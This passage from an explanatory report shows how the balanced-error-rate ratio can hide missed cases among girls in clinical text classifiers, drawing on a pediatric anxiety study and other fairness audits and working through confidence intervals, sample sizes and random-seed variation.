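Whatever its cutoff, the BER ratio is a simple function of the two gaps. Subtracting the male BER from the female BER gives

BER gap = (female FNR + female FPR) / 2 − (male FNR + male FPR) / 2

and grouping the terms by type of error gives

**BER gap = (FNR gap + FPR gap) / 2**

Since the female BER is the male BER plus the BER gap, dividing by the male BER gives

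**BER ratio = 1 + BER gap / male BER**

The ratio therefore depends on the FNR gap, the FPR gap and the level of error among boys. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier misses more girls needs only the FNR gap, which either of the other two can obscure. The invented classifiers below show how.

| | Cancellation | Dilution | Dependence on overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys' FNR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
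| Boys' FPR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Girls' FNR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Girls' FPR | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Boys' BER | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Girls' BER | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| FNR gap | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| FPR gap | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| BER ratio | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Result with a cutoff of 1.25 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The ratio can also exceed the cutoff when there is no FNR gap. If FNR is 0.30 for both sexes and FPR is 0.30 for boys and 0.46 for girls, the ratio is 1.27. The ratio alone therefore does not show whether a classifier misses girls more often than boys.

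### Cancellation

If the classifier misses more girls but also wrongly flags fewer of them, the two gaps have opposite signs and offset each other. In the first column of the table, they offset exactly, so the BER ratio is 1.00. As before, the classifier misses 24 more girls than it would at the boys' rate, but it now wrongly flags only 144 of the 800 girls without anxiety, 96 fewer than at the boys' rate. Accuracy is even more misleading. It is 77.2% for girls and 70.0% for boys, which would suggest that the classifier favors girls.

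For girls as a group, the classifier has the same overall quality but makes a different trade between the two errors, which suggests that a lower threshold for girls might fix the problem. But the balanced-error ratio hides that the reduction in false alarms benefits girls without anxiety, while the missed cases harm girls who have it. Treating the outcome as even also means accepting that 96 avoided false alarms make up for 24 missed cases, a judgment about relative harm that is built into the plain average without any medical evidence.

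One would expect cancellation if a classifier gave girls systematically lower scores, so it does not require an unlikely coincidence. Suppose the scores of boys with and without anxiety form two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart, and the threshold lies midway between them. FNR and FPR are then both 0.31. Now suppose girls' scores form the same two curves, shifted down by 0.3 standard deviations. Fewer girls reach the threshold, whether or not they have anxiety, so their FNR rises to 0.42 and their FPR falls to 0.21. The FNR gap is 11 points, but the BER ratio is only 1.03.

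The ratio barely changes because the midway threshold minimizes BER, and small shifts away from a minimum have little effect. Developers often aim for that threshold. If scores are calibrated and half the patients in the sample have the condition, a threshold of 0.5 minimizes both total errors and BER. The BER ratio is therefore least sensitive to a downward shift in girls' scores at the threshold a developer is most likely to choose. Real classifiers can show the same pattern. Among five-year-olds, the anxiety classifier had an FNR gap of 13 points but a BER ratio of 1.04.

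### Dilution

Even when the FPRs are equal and so don't offset the FNR gap, averaging the two error rates halves it. In the second column of the table, a 12-point FNR gap becomes a 6-point BER gap. The boys' BER is 0.30 and the girls' is 0.36, so the ratio is 1.20. It shows a BER only 20% higher for girls, although their FNR is 40% higher.

The size of the gap that would trigger the alarm follows from the formulas. A ratio above 1.25 requires the BER gap to exceed a quarter of the male BER:

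(FNR gap + FPR gap) / 2 > 0.25 × male BER

If the FPRs are equal, the FPR gap is zero, and multiplying both sides by 2 leaves

**FNR gap > male BER / 2**

| Male BER | Largest FNR gap that passes, if FPRs are equal | Additional girls missed per 200 with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 30 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 40 |

If girls also have a lower false-positive rate (FPR), the FNR gap must be even larger for the classifier to fail. With a male BER of 0.30 and an FPR 5 points lower for girls, the classifier fails only when the FNR gap exceeds 20 points.

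Dilution is worst when false alarms are common, as they may be in a screening program that uses a low threshold to catch most cases. Suppose such a program wrongly flags half of the healthy children of each sex, and misses 10% of boys and 20% of girls with the condition. It misses girls at twice the rate of boys, but BER is 0.35 for girls and 0.30 for boys, so the ratio is 1.17 and the program passes. If it wrongly flagged only 10% of healthy children of each sex and missed the same patients, the ratio would be 1.50 and the program would fail.

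The BER ratio works better when false alarms are rare. If FPR is 0.02 for both sexes and FNR is 0.52 for girls and 0.40 for boys, the FNR gap is again 12 points, but the BER ratio is 1.29. This is close to the FNR ratio of 1.30 because false alarms add almost nothing to either average. An auditor then gets nearly the same answer from the BER ratio as from comparing FNRs directly, though the direct comparison is simpler.

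### Dependence on overall quality

The third classifier in the table above is much better than the other two. It misses 16% of girls with anxiety instead of 42%, and its FNR gap is 6 points instead of 12. But it is the only one that fails, because the same BER gap moves the ratio further from 1 when the male BER is small.

There is some justification for ranking the better classifier as less equal. It misses girls at 1.6 times the rate of boys, while the others miss them at 1.4 times the rate, so an auditor who cares about relative differences would rank it the same way. But a gap of 6 points means 12 more girls missed per 200 with the condition than at the boys' rate, and a gap of 12 points means 24 more. For a hospital choosing a program, the number of girls missed matters more than the ratio, and the classifier that fails the ratio test is better for girls on every count.

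Judging classifiers by the ratio also gives developers a poor incentive. If all four of the third classifier's error rates rose by 5 points, FNR would be 0.21 for girls and 0.15 for boys, and FPR would be 0.15 for both. The FNR gap would still be 6 points, but the ratio would fall from 1.30 to 1.20 and the classifier would pass. If a developer instead cut all four of the second classifier's error rates by 10 points, it would miss 20 fewer of every 200 girls with anxiety, but its ratio would rise from 1.20 to 1.30 and it would no longer pass.

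## What did the pediatric anxiety study find, and could its gaps be chance?

The anxiety classifier that Ive and colleagues built missed a larger share of girls than of boys at all five ages they tested. By the BER ratio, it was biased against girls at only one age, mainly because of false alarms. The FNR gap averaged 9 percentage points. At a single age, a gap of that size could easily be due to which children were in the test set, but five gaps in the same direction are much harder to explain by chance.

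The team posted the study as a preprint in December 2024, and *Communications Medicine* published it on March 5, 2026. The error rates below come from the preprint. Cincinnati Children's repeats two of the preprint's main figures in its account of the published version. Boys' notes were about 500 words longer than girls', and editing the training notes reduced the bias by up to 27%.

### The children and the model

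For each child with an anxiety diagnosis, the team chose a control of the same age and sex without one. They sorted the children into five age groups, labeled 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15, and trained a model for each. The training sets ranged from 3,656 records at age 10 to 5,064 at age 15, and contained 20,454 in total. Half of the records in the preprint belong to controls, although Cincinnati Children's describes the data as nearly 20,000 anxiety cases.

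Because of the matching, half of the girls and half of the boys have anxiety at every age. Sex alone therefore does not predict the diagnosis, and a difference in prevalence cannot explain the FNR gap. A shortage of girls in the training data cannot explain it either, because the gap was 13 points both at age 5, when girls made up 36% of the records, and at age 15, when they made up 69%.

For each child, the team joined all the notes from before the first anxiety diagnosis into a single input text of roughly 3,900 words. Average accuracy was only about 0.61, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Depending on the age group, between 17% and 35% of the predicted probabilities fell between 0.4 and 0.6, which the team counts as uncertain. Girls had more of these uncertain predictions than boys at every age except 15.

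A model this weak would raise mostly false alarms in an ordinary clinic. On average, it flagged 55% of the girls with anxiety and 36% of the girls without it. If 10% of girls had anxiety, only about one in seven of the girls it flagged would have it. Few hospitals would want to use such a model, so the study is better evidence of how a gap can escape notice than of harm to patients.

### Error rates by sex and race

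| Age | Girls' FNR | Boys' FNR | FNR gap | Girls' FPR | Boys' FPR | FPR gap | BER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | +0.13 | 0.52 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.58 | +0.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.28 | +0.08 | 0.51 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.28 | +0.08 | 0.36 | 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.42 | +0.13 | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 1.15 |
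| Mean | 0.45 | 0.36 | +0.09 | 0.36 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 1.12 |

At age 15, the model missed 55% of girls with anxiety and 42% of boys, but the BER ratio was 1.15, below the limit of 1.25. At age 5, the gap was also 13 points and the ratio was 1.04, so the two largest FNR gaps in the study both passed. At age 12, the ratio was below 1, which would suggest that the model did slightly worse on boys, but the share of girls it missed was 8 points higher.

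Cancellation explains the low ratios at ages 5 and 12, where the model also had a lower FPR for girls. At age 15, the FPRs were almost equal, so the low ratio is mainly due to dilution. BER is 1 minus accuracy in these matched samples, so comparing accuracy would have misled an auditor in the same way.

The model failed the test only at age 10, where the ratio was 1.33. The BER gap there was 11 points, 7 from girls' higher FPR and 4 from their higher FNR. With equal FPRs, the ratio would have been about 1.12 and the model would have passed, even with the same 8-point FNR gap.

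Ive and colleagues conclude that FNR is the most revealing of their measures, and the table supports them. They also say that FPR stays roughly the same for the two sexes, but this is true only of the average, which differs by 1 point because individual gaps ranging from −12 to +14 points largely cancel out. Among children without anxiety, a 10-year-old girl was much more likely than a boy of her age to be flagged, and a 12-year-old girl was much less likely.

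The preprint reports a similar but weaker pattern by race. Averaged over the five ages, FNR was 5 points higher for children of other races than for white children. It was 18 points higher at age 15 but 9 points lower at age 10. FPR was lower for children of other races at every age. The team did not match on race, so anxiety prevalence also differed, ranging from 41% to 47% among children of other races and from 51% to 53% among white children. The preprint's text reports accuracy as 3 points lower for children of other races, but the figures in its table average 1 point higher.

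### Differences between girls' and boys' notes

Ive and colleagues examined the notes for the source of the sex gap. Boys' notes were on average about 540 words longer than girls'. The vocabularies also differed. The team measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words that occur in both sets of notes divided by the number that occur in either. The index averaged 0.54, and the team takes values above 0.7 as a sign of similarity.

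They suspect that part of the reason is where the children were seen. At age 5, girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioral pediatrics, while boys' notes very often came from specialist departments such as neurology and gastroenterology, which keep records differently. Boys' notes at that age came from more than 400 care sites and girls' from 337, but there were nearly twice as many boys, which could explain some of that difference.

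Medical terms made up about a fifth of the words in both boys' and girls' notes. Because boys' notes were longer, they contained more of these terms, roughly 830 for a boy and 720 for a girl at age 5. The boys' notes may therefore have held more information, although the team infers that their extra length is mostly material without diagnostic value.

If these differences caused the FNR gap, one would expect the gap to be largest at the ages where the notes differ most.

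| Age | FNR gap | Extra words in boys' notes | Overlap in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 696 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 755 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 732 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 505 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 27 | 0.42 |

The difference in note length does not match the pattern of FNR gaps. It was greatest at age 8, where the gap was smallest, and almost absent at age 15, where the gap was largest. Vocabulary overlap matches somewhat better, since it was lowest at ages 5 and 15, but at age 12, where it was highest, the gap was twice as large as at age 8. The correlation between overlap and FNR gap is −0.49, and with only five pairs of numbers, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 40% of the time. The preprint's statement that FNR correlates well with the text statistics is too strong. The team also ran a better test, changing the notes and retraining the model, which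 narrowed the average gap somewhat.

The team also used LIME, a tool that deletes words from a text and records how the prediction changes, to find which words drove the most confident predictions. Predictions of anxiety often depended on words such as "therapist", "psychotherapy" and "anxiety", and predictions of no anxiety on words such as "eye", "glasses" and "hearing". The model seems to have learned partly which clinics a child had visited. The word "anxiety" appeared in notes from before the first diagnosis, which suggests that some clinicians already suspected it.

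About 10% of the influential words for predictions of anxiety were names or gendered pronouns, including "she". Because the matching makes sex uninformative, using these words doesn't improve a model's predictions. But they are a doubtful explanation for the missed girls, because if "she" pushed predictions toward anxiety, as its place on that list suggests, the model would have missed fewer girls.

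### How large a gap can chance produce?

A test set is a sample. Had other children been in it, both FNRs would have come out somewhat differently, and so would the gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another:

**SE = √[ F(1 − F) / n + M(1 − M) / m ]**

Here F and M are the female and male FNRs, and n and m are the numbers of girls and boys with anxiety in the test set. The gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

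Suppose that the team used the common split of 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, so that each test set was a quarter the size of its training set. At age 15 there would then be 437 girls and 196 boys with anxiety, and the standard error would be

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 437 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 196) = 0.043

The same calculation for every age gives the following.

| Age | Girls with anxiety (assumed) | Boys with anxiety (assumed) | FNR gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
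|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 188 | 335 | 0.13 | 0.042 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| 8 | 194 | 291 | 0.04 | 0.045 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| 10 | 201 | 256 | 0.08 | 0.044 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| 12 | 252 | 206 | 0.08 | 0.044 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| 15 | 437 | 196 | 0.13 | 0.043 | 0.05 to 0.21 |

The 4-point gap at age 8 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 13-point gaps at ages 5 and 15 are about three times their standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one of every 500 samples. These two results depend on the assumed data split, though. If the team held back only 10% of the data, the standard errors would be 50% larger, and the confidence intervals at ages 5 and 15 would only just exclude zero.

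An interval that includes zero does not show that the model treats girls and boys alike. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, propose first stating the largest acceptable difference, then claiming fairness only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. Their illustration allows a ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 between the two rates, but they stress that the real limits should come from ethical and clinical judgment. In their standard example, where sensitivity is 0.75 and the FNR is therefore 0.25, showing that two groups have equivalent sensitivity takes about 1,200 patients. Showing equivalent FNRs takes about 11,100, because the same difference is larger relative to 0.25 than to 0.75.

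The verdict from their method also depends heavily on the limits chosen. With the assumed numbers, the FNR ratio at age 8 was 1.07, with a 90% interval from 0.94 to 1.21, so the model would count as fair under a ratio limit of 1.25. But when boys' FNR is 0.58, that limit permits a gap of more than 14 percentage points. Under a limit of 5 points in either direction, the result would be inconclusive, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from −3 to 11 points.

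### Bootstrap intervals

Many auditors calculate the interval with a bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size, and then recalculate the gap. They repeat this many times, often 1,000, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap is convenient for quantities such as the BER ratio, whose standard error is hard to derive.

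*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) used 1,000 such draws to get intervals for sensitivity and specificity in each subgroup, and counted a disparity as substantial only if the two groups' intervals did not overlap. When two rates have equal standard errors, the gap between them must be 41% larger for their 95% intervals to separate than for the 95% interval of the gap itself to exclude zero. An auditor who follows this rule will miss some real gaps, so it is better to calculate an interval for the gap directly.

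Ratios judged against a fixed cutoff need intervals too. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) compared a fixed cutoff with intervals that account for group size, applying both to the share of each group that a model selects. For one small group, the fixed cutoff signaled a violation in about half of the random train-test splits, while the interval gave the same result in every split.

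The anxiety study's BER ratios have the same weakness. With the assumed test sets, the 95% interval around the ratio of 1.33 at age 10, the only failure, runs from about 1.13 to 1.58. The interval runs from 0.99 to 1.36 at age 15 and from 0.95 to 1.27 at age 8. Three of the five pass-or-fail verdicts might therefore have been different with other children.

### Five gaps in the same direction

The five ages together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. If the direction of each gap were due to chance alone, the probability that all five would go against girls would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. An auditor who had no reason to expect girls to do worse should double this to about 6%, because five gaps against boys would have been just as striking.

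Averaging the gaps takes their size into account, which counting their directions does not. If the five test sets contain different children, the sampling errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the average is 1.9 points with the assumed numbers. The average gap of 9.2 points is then nearly five times its standard error, with a 95% interval from 5 to 13 points. With the smaller test sets, the interval would run from about 3 to 15 points.

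Another calculation uses only the spread of the five gaps, so it requires no assumption about the test sets. Their standard deviation is 3.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.8 / √5 = 1.7 points. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96, which gives a range from 4 to 14 points. This range excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the average gap. Neither calculation accounts for errors that affect every age alike, such as mistakes in the diagnosis codes.

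The same method gives much less certain results for the study's other comparisons. The interval for the average FPR gap runs from −14 to +12 points, so the study has not shown that girls and boys without anxiety are equally likely to be flagged by mistake. The interval for the FNR gap by race runs from −7 to +17 points.

The results also give little evidence that the gap changes with age. In the preprint, the gap was as large at age 5 as in adolescence, although Cincinnati Children's reports that it was most pronounced in adolescence. Even the 9-point difference between the gaps at age 15 (13 points) and age 8 (4 points) could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 points. All five results are compatible with a single underlying gap of about 9 points.

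These averages keep the sign of each gap. Dropping the signs would inflate them, as Ceross and Zhu (2026) explain in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. When the true gap is zero, positive and negative errors cancel on average, but their absolute values do not. In one of their examples, two groups of 500 and 2,000 observations have the same true rate of 0.5, yet the absolute gap averages 2 points. Averaging ten such audits makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the inflation. In the anxiety study, the absolute FPR gaps average 8 points. Sampling error alone would produce an average of about 3 points even if there were no true gap at any age.

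Ceross and Zhu also found that the choice of bootstrap matters for such absolute gaps. They simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap in true-positive rates, and calculated two standard kinds of 95% interval from the same random draws. The first kind contained the true change in 92% of the audits and the second in 85%, although the two were equally wide. The second kind led to 376 correct conclusions instead of 78, but also to 43 wrong ones instead of 3.

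### How many cases does an audit need?

An auditor can work out in advance how many patients it takes to detect a gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the common error rates. For an FNR gap, with equal numbers of girls and boys who have the condition, their formula reduces to

**cases per sex = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F(1 − F) + M(1 − M)] / (F − M)²**

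The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a gap that is really there. For the study's average rates of 0.45 and 0.36, this is

7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2304) / 0.0081 ≈ 460

The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks. The table assumes an FNR of 0.36 for boys and the prevalences from the earlier invented example (20% for girls and 12% for boys).

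| FNR gap to detect | Cases needed per sex | Girls to include | Boys to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 220 | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| 0.09 | 460 | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 1,480 | 7,400 | 12,300 |
| 0.03 | 4,080 | 20,400 | 34,000 |

Only patients with the condition contribute to FNR, so an audit of ordinary patients has to be several times larger than one with matched controls. In an example with American census data, Singh and colleagues found that an audit of true-positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of the share of each group that the model selects. Showing that a gap exceeds some tolerated level also takes more cases than showing that it exceeds zero. If the true gap is 9 points and the tolerance is 5, the last term of the formula becomes 0.04², and the audit needs about 2,300 cases per sex.

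If the anxiety study split its data 80/20, none of its five test sets would have had 460 cases of each sex. Each would have had only about an even chance of detecting a 9-point gap, so it is unsurprising that only two of the five intervals exclude zero. Combined, the test sets would have included about 1,270 girls and 1,280 boys with anxiety, easily enough to detect a gap of that size. A hospital that audited only one of these age groups might well have found no gap and concluded that the model was fair.

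### Training the model again

All these intervals treat the trained model as fixed, but training also involves chance. Software shuffles the order of the patients' data and gives the network's new final layer random starting values. A number called the seed determines both. Two developers who use the same data and code but different seeds get different models, and possibly different gaps.

Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) studied this in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, using classifiers much like the anxiety model. They trained an encoder-based classifier on notes from a Boston intensive care unit with 1,000 pairs of random seeds, for tasks such as predicting death in hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Even among seeds whose overall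 AUC was within 0.01 of the best, the differences in AUC between demographic groups varied widely.

Much of that variation came from small groups. When the researchers cut every group in the test data to the size of the smallest, the results for the large groups became just as erratic. They also found that a seed that produced small gaps on one set of patients often produced larger ones on another. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one that looks fairest may therefore gain very little.

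Results from outside medicine support the same conclusion. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned language models to recognize toxic comments. Across random seeds, one model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its equalized-odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) trace most of this variation to the order of the training data. By changing the order for a single pass through the data, they could shift a model's accuracy for particular groups with little effect on its overall performance.

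Bootstrap intervals miss this source of error because they resample patients without retraining the model. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition system with six different seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six results spanned 4.7 percentage points, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.8 points wide. The team also compared the effect of changing the seed with that of changing the system's design. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, but only 9% of the variation in the gap between men and women. More training data reduced the seed's effect.

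The anxiety study used a separate model for each age. Random variation in training should differ between ages and add to the spread of the five gaps, so the interval of 4 to 14 points already partly accounts for it. The FNR gaps vary no more than expected from sampling error alone. The FPR gaps vary more than twice as much. The models also differed greatly in how often they flagged children. At the same threshold of 0.5, and with half the children in both groups having anxiety, the model for age 5 flagged about 69% of boys and the model for age 8 only 28%. Repeated training runs at each age would show how much of this variation is due to chance in training.

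### Running the same model again

A fine-tuned encoder normally returns the same number each time it processes the same notes, but a generative model may not, because it usually selects its words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a clinical agent, a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. They ran it ten times on each of sixteen invented cases. With nothing changed, two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. This rate was lowest for transfers to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for warnings about controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

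This matters for a common kind of audit, in which the auditor changes only the patient's stated sex and counts how often the decision changes. Suppose the model refers a patient with probability p when the notes describe a man and q when they describe a woman. The probability that one run of each will disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] / 2 + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average rate at which the model gives different answers to the same input, and only the second term reflects sex. If describing the patient as a woman lowers the chance of referral by 10 points, it adds only 1 point to the rate of disagreement, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the changes, since random disagreements should favor each sex equally often.

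Even a model with no deliberate randomness can give slightly different results on different computers, because chips and software round numbers differently. In *Same Model, Different People* (November 2026), Zhang and Chu tested whether this changes the outcome of fairness audits. On four tasks, including predicting hospital readmission, they kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and varied only how the computer ran them. Changes in the arithmetic alone altered about 40 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on two common chips, but did not change any audit verdict in the main tests.

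Low-precision settings, which hospitals might use to save money, had larger effects. One of them raised the share of people whom a second language model selected from 45% to 54%, and the model then passed an audit by sex that it had failed before. But at the thresholds fixed in advance, the only pass or fail verdicts that changed were those whose sampling interval had already contained the cutoff. For the smaller language model and the simpler models, 6 of the 17 such verdicts changed, and none of the other 43 did. By that standard, the anxiety study's BER verdicts that a change of hardware or software might reverse are those at ages 8, 10 and 15.

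## Do other audits find missed women without extra false alarms?

The pediatric anxiety classifier missed more girls than boys but, on average, wrongly flagged about the same share of each. Checking for this pattern elsewhere requires the FNR and FPR for both sexes, and most audits of clinical text classifiers omit at least one of these rates. No audit that reports both rates, or allows them to be calculated, clearly shows the same pattern for women. The closest match is an Australian study in which the classifier missed older patients.

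If women have both a higher FPR and a higher FNR than men, the classifier is worse at telling which women have the condition, and the BER ratio will usually show this.

### Missed cases among older patients

*Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on discharge summaries, the notes clinicians write when a patient leaves hospital. The summaries came from 859 patients of an infectious diseases service in Sydney and averaged 300 words. One of the researchers read them all and labeled 149 patients as people who inject drugs. The best combination of diagnosis codes would have found only 32% of those 149.

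The best model overall, Llama 3.3, received written instructions but no fine-tuning. The counts below follow from its reported error rates.

| | Under 52 | 52 or older | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who inject drugs | 121 | 28 | 48 | 101 |
| – missed | 14 | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Other patients | 322 | 388 | 225 | 485 |
| – wrongly flagged | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FNR | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
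| FPR | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 96.4% |

The model missed 46% of the older patients who injected drugs and 12% of the younger ones, with almost no false alarms in either group. Only 28 older patients injected drugs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The formula for the standard error of a gap gives a 95% interval of 15 to 54 points, which still excludes zero.

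Because false alarms were so rare, the gap is visible in the BER ratio, which was about 3.9, but not in accuracy, which was slightly higher for the older patients.

The summaries of all 27 missed patients mentioned injecting, often indirectly, and for 17 of those patients they described it as something in the past. Older patients may be more likely to have stopped injecting years ago, which could explain part of the gap.

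There is no sign of the pattern by sex. The model missed a smaller share of women than of men, although the 95% interval for the FNR gap (−18 to +7 points) does not rule out a modest gap against women.

Subgroup comparisons are easy to get backwards. In the study by Goodman‐Meza and colleagues, the model flagged 42% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 12% of other patients. The paper reports that the model flagged Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients less often, with rates of 0.58 and 0.88, but those are the shares it left unflagged.

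### When both error rates differ

One often-cited kind of result is a large FNR gap reported without the FPR. In *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*, Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect anorexia from a year of public tweets in Spanish. Psychologists and psychiatrists had judged from the tweets that 177 users showed signs of anorexia and 326 did not. Software predicted each user's sex from their name, profile and photograph, with about 84% accuracy.

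The abstract gives an FNR of 0.082 for women and 0.005 for men. The logistic regression that the team chose for its later tests had rates of 0.136 and 0.012. There were 127 women and 50 men with signs of anorexia, so this classifier missed about 17 women and at most one man. At the women's rate, it would have missed about seven men on average, and only rarely one or none.

The team did not report FPR, but it did report balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus BER, so

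**FPR = 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy) − FNR**

Balanced accuracy was 0.793 for women and 0.948 for men, which gives an FPR of about 0.28 for women and 0.09 for men. These FPRs are rough estimates, because the F1 scores in the same table do not fit them. If they are approximately right, the classifier produced both false negatives and false positives far more often for women. The BER ratio would be about 4, so an audit using that ratio would detect this large disparity.

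Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest that women talk more about diets and food whether or not they have an eating disorder, so the tweets of women with and without anorexia look more alike than those of men. This would produce both missed cases and false alarms. Four of the five clinicians were also more accurate for men than for women when compared with the panel's final labels. A shortage of female examples is an unlikely cause, since women made up 72% of the users with anorexia.

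The team tried several remedies, with modest results. Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, reduced the women's FNR from 0.136 to 0.111 but raised the men's from 0.012 to 0.040. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 7, but slightly more than half of that reduction came from missing more men. A second method raised the women's FNR to 0.154, and a third changed neither rate. Training a separate model for each sex widened the gap, apparently because the men's data had helped the shared model classify women.

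Error rates can also differ in women's favor. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted type 2 diabetes from notes written before diagnosis. They tested their models on 712 patients from a private collection of US hospital records and 291 from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. In each test set, they matched patients with and without diabetes by age, sex and race.

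They reported the sex gap in sensitivity and the gap in the share of patients flagged, but not the FPR gap. The matching makes it possible to recover it. When half of each sex has the condition, the share flagged is the average of sensitivity and FPR, so

**FPR gap = 2 × gap in share flagged − gap in sensitivity**

The results below are accurate to about 1.5 points because the published figures are rounded. A negative gap means women had the lower error rate.

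| Model | FNR gap, private records | FPR gap, private records | FNR gap, Boston | FPR gap, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITGNN, which maps events in the notes and their order | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| CLSTM, an older type of neural network | 0 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | −0.06 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| REVEAL, in which one language model checks another | −0.06 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.18 |

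On the Boston notes, three of the models made both errors less often for women than for men, while REVEAL made both more often for women. All four models used notes from the same patients, so differences between men's and women's notes cannot by themselves determine which sex a classifier makes fewer errors for.

None of the eight results shows more missed women without extra false alarms. The Boston figures are also imprecise because only 147 patients in that test set had diabetes. Even with equal numbers of men and women, the 95% interval around an FNR gap would extend about 16 points either way. REVEAL's 10-point gap could therefore easily be chance, and the gaps of 19 and 20 points in women's favor barely exceed what chance would usually produce.

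### Audits without false-positive rates

Two other studies compare the sexes, but their comparisons cannot answer the question. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* examined 3,828 mental health visits to Southern California emergency departments by children aged 6 to 17. Reviewers read the records and found that 46% of the visits involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers compared classifiers that used different parts of the record.

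With only diagnosis codes and the stated reason for the visit, the classifier did worse for boys (AUC 0.82) than for girls (0.90), and the 95% intervals did not overlap. For Hispanic boys under 13, the AUC was 0.68. When the researchers added all the other structured data and a language model's scores of the notes, the AUC reached at least 0.90 in each of 20 demographic groups and rose to 0.97 for Hispanic boys under 13.

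This is the most encouraging result of its kind because a richer record narrowed the differences between groups without any adjustment for sex. But AUC depends on how the scores rank patients, not on any threshold, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 for both sexes could miss girls more often, boys more often, or both equally often.

The other study comes from social work. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) predicted the level of housing that 471 homeless clients of an outreach organization would reach, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing. Men outnumbered women by about four to one. Sensitivity was lower for women in most models, especially after fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to the small number of women in the training data.

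Lee and colleagues show these differences only in charts and do not report false-positive rates. Their test set was 15% of the data, about 71 people, of whom perhaps 14 were women, spread over four outcomes. If four women had a given outcome, one wrong prediction among them would change the classifier's sensitivity for women with that outcome by 25 points.

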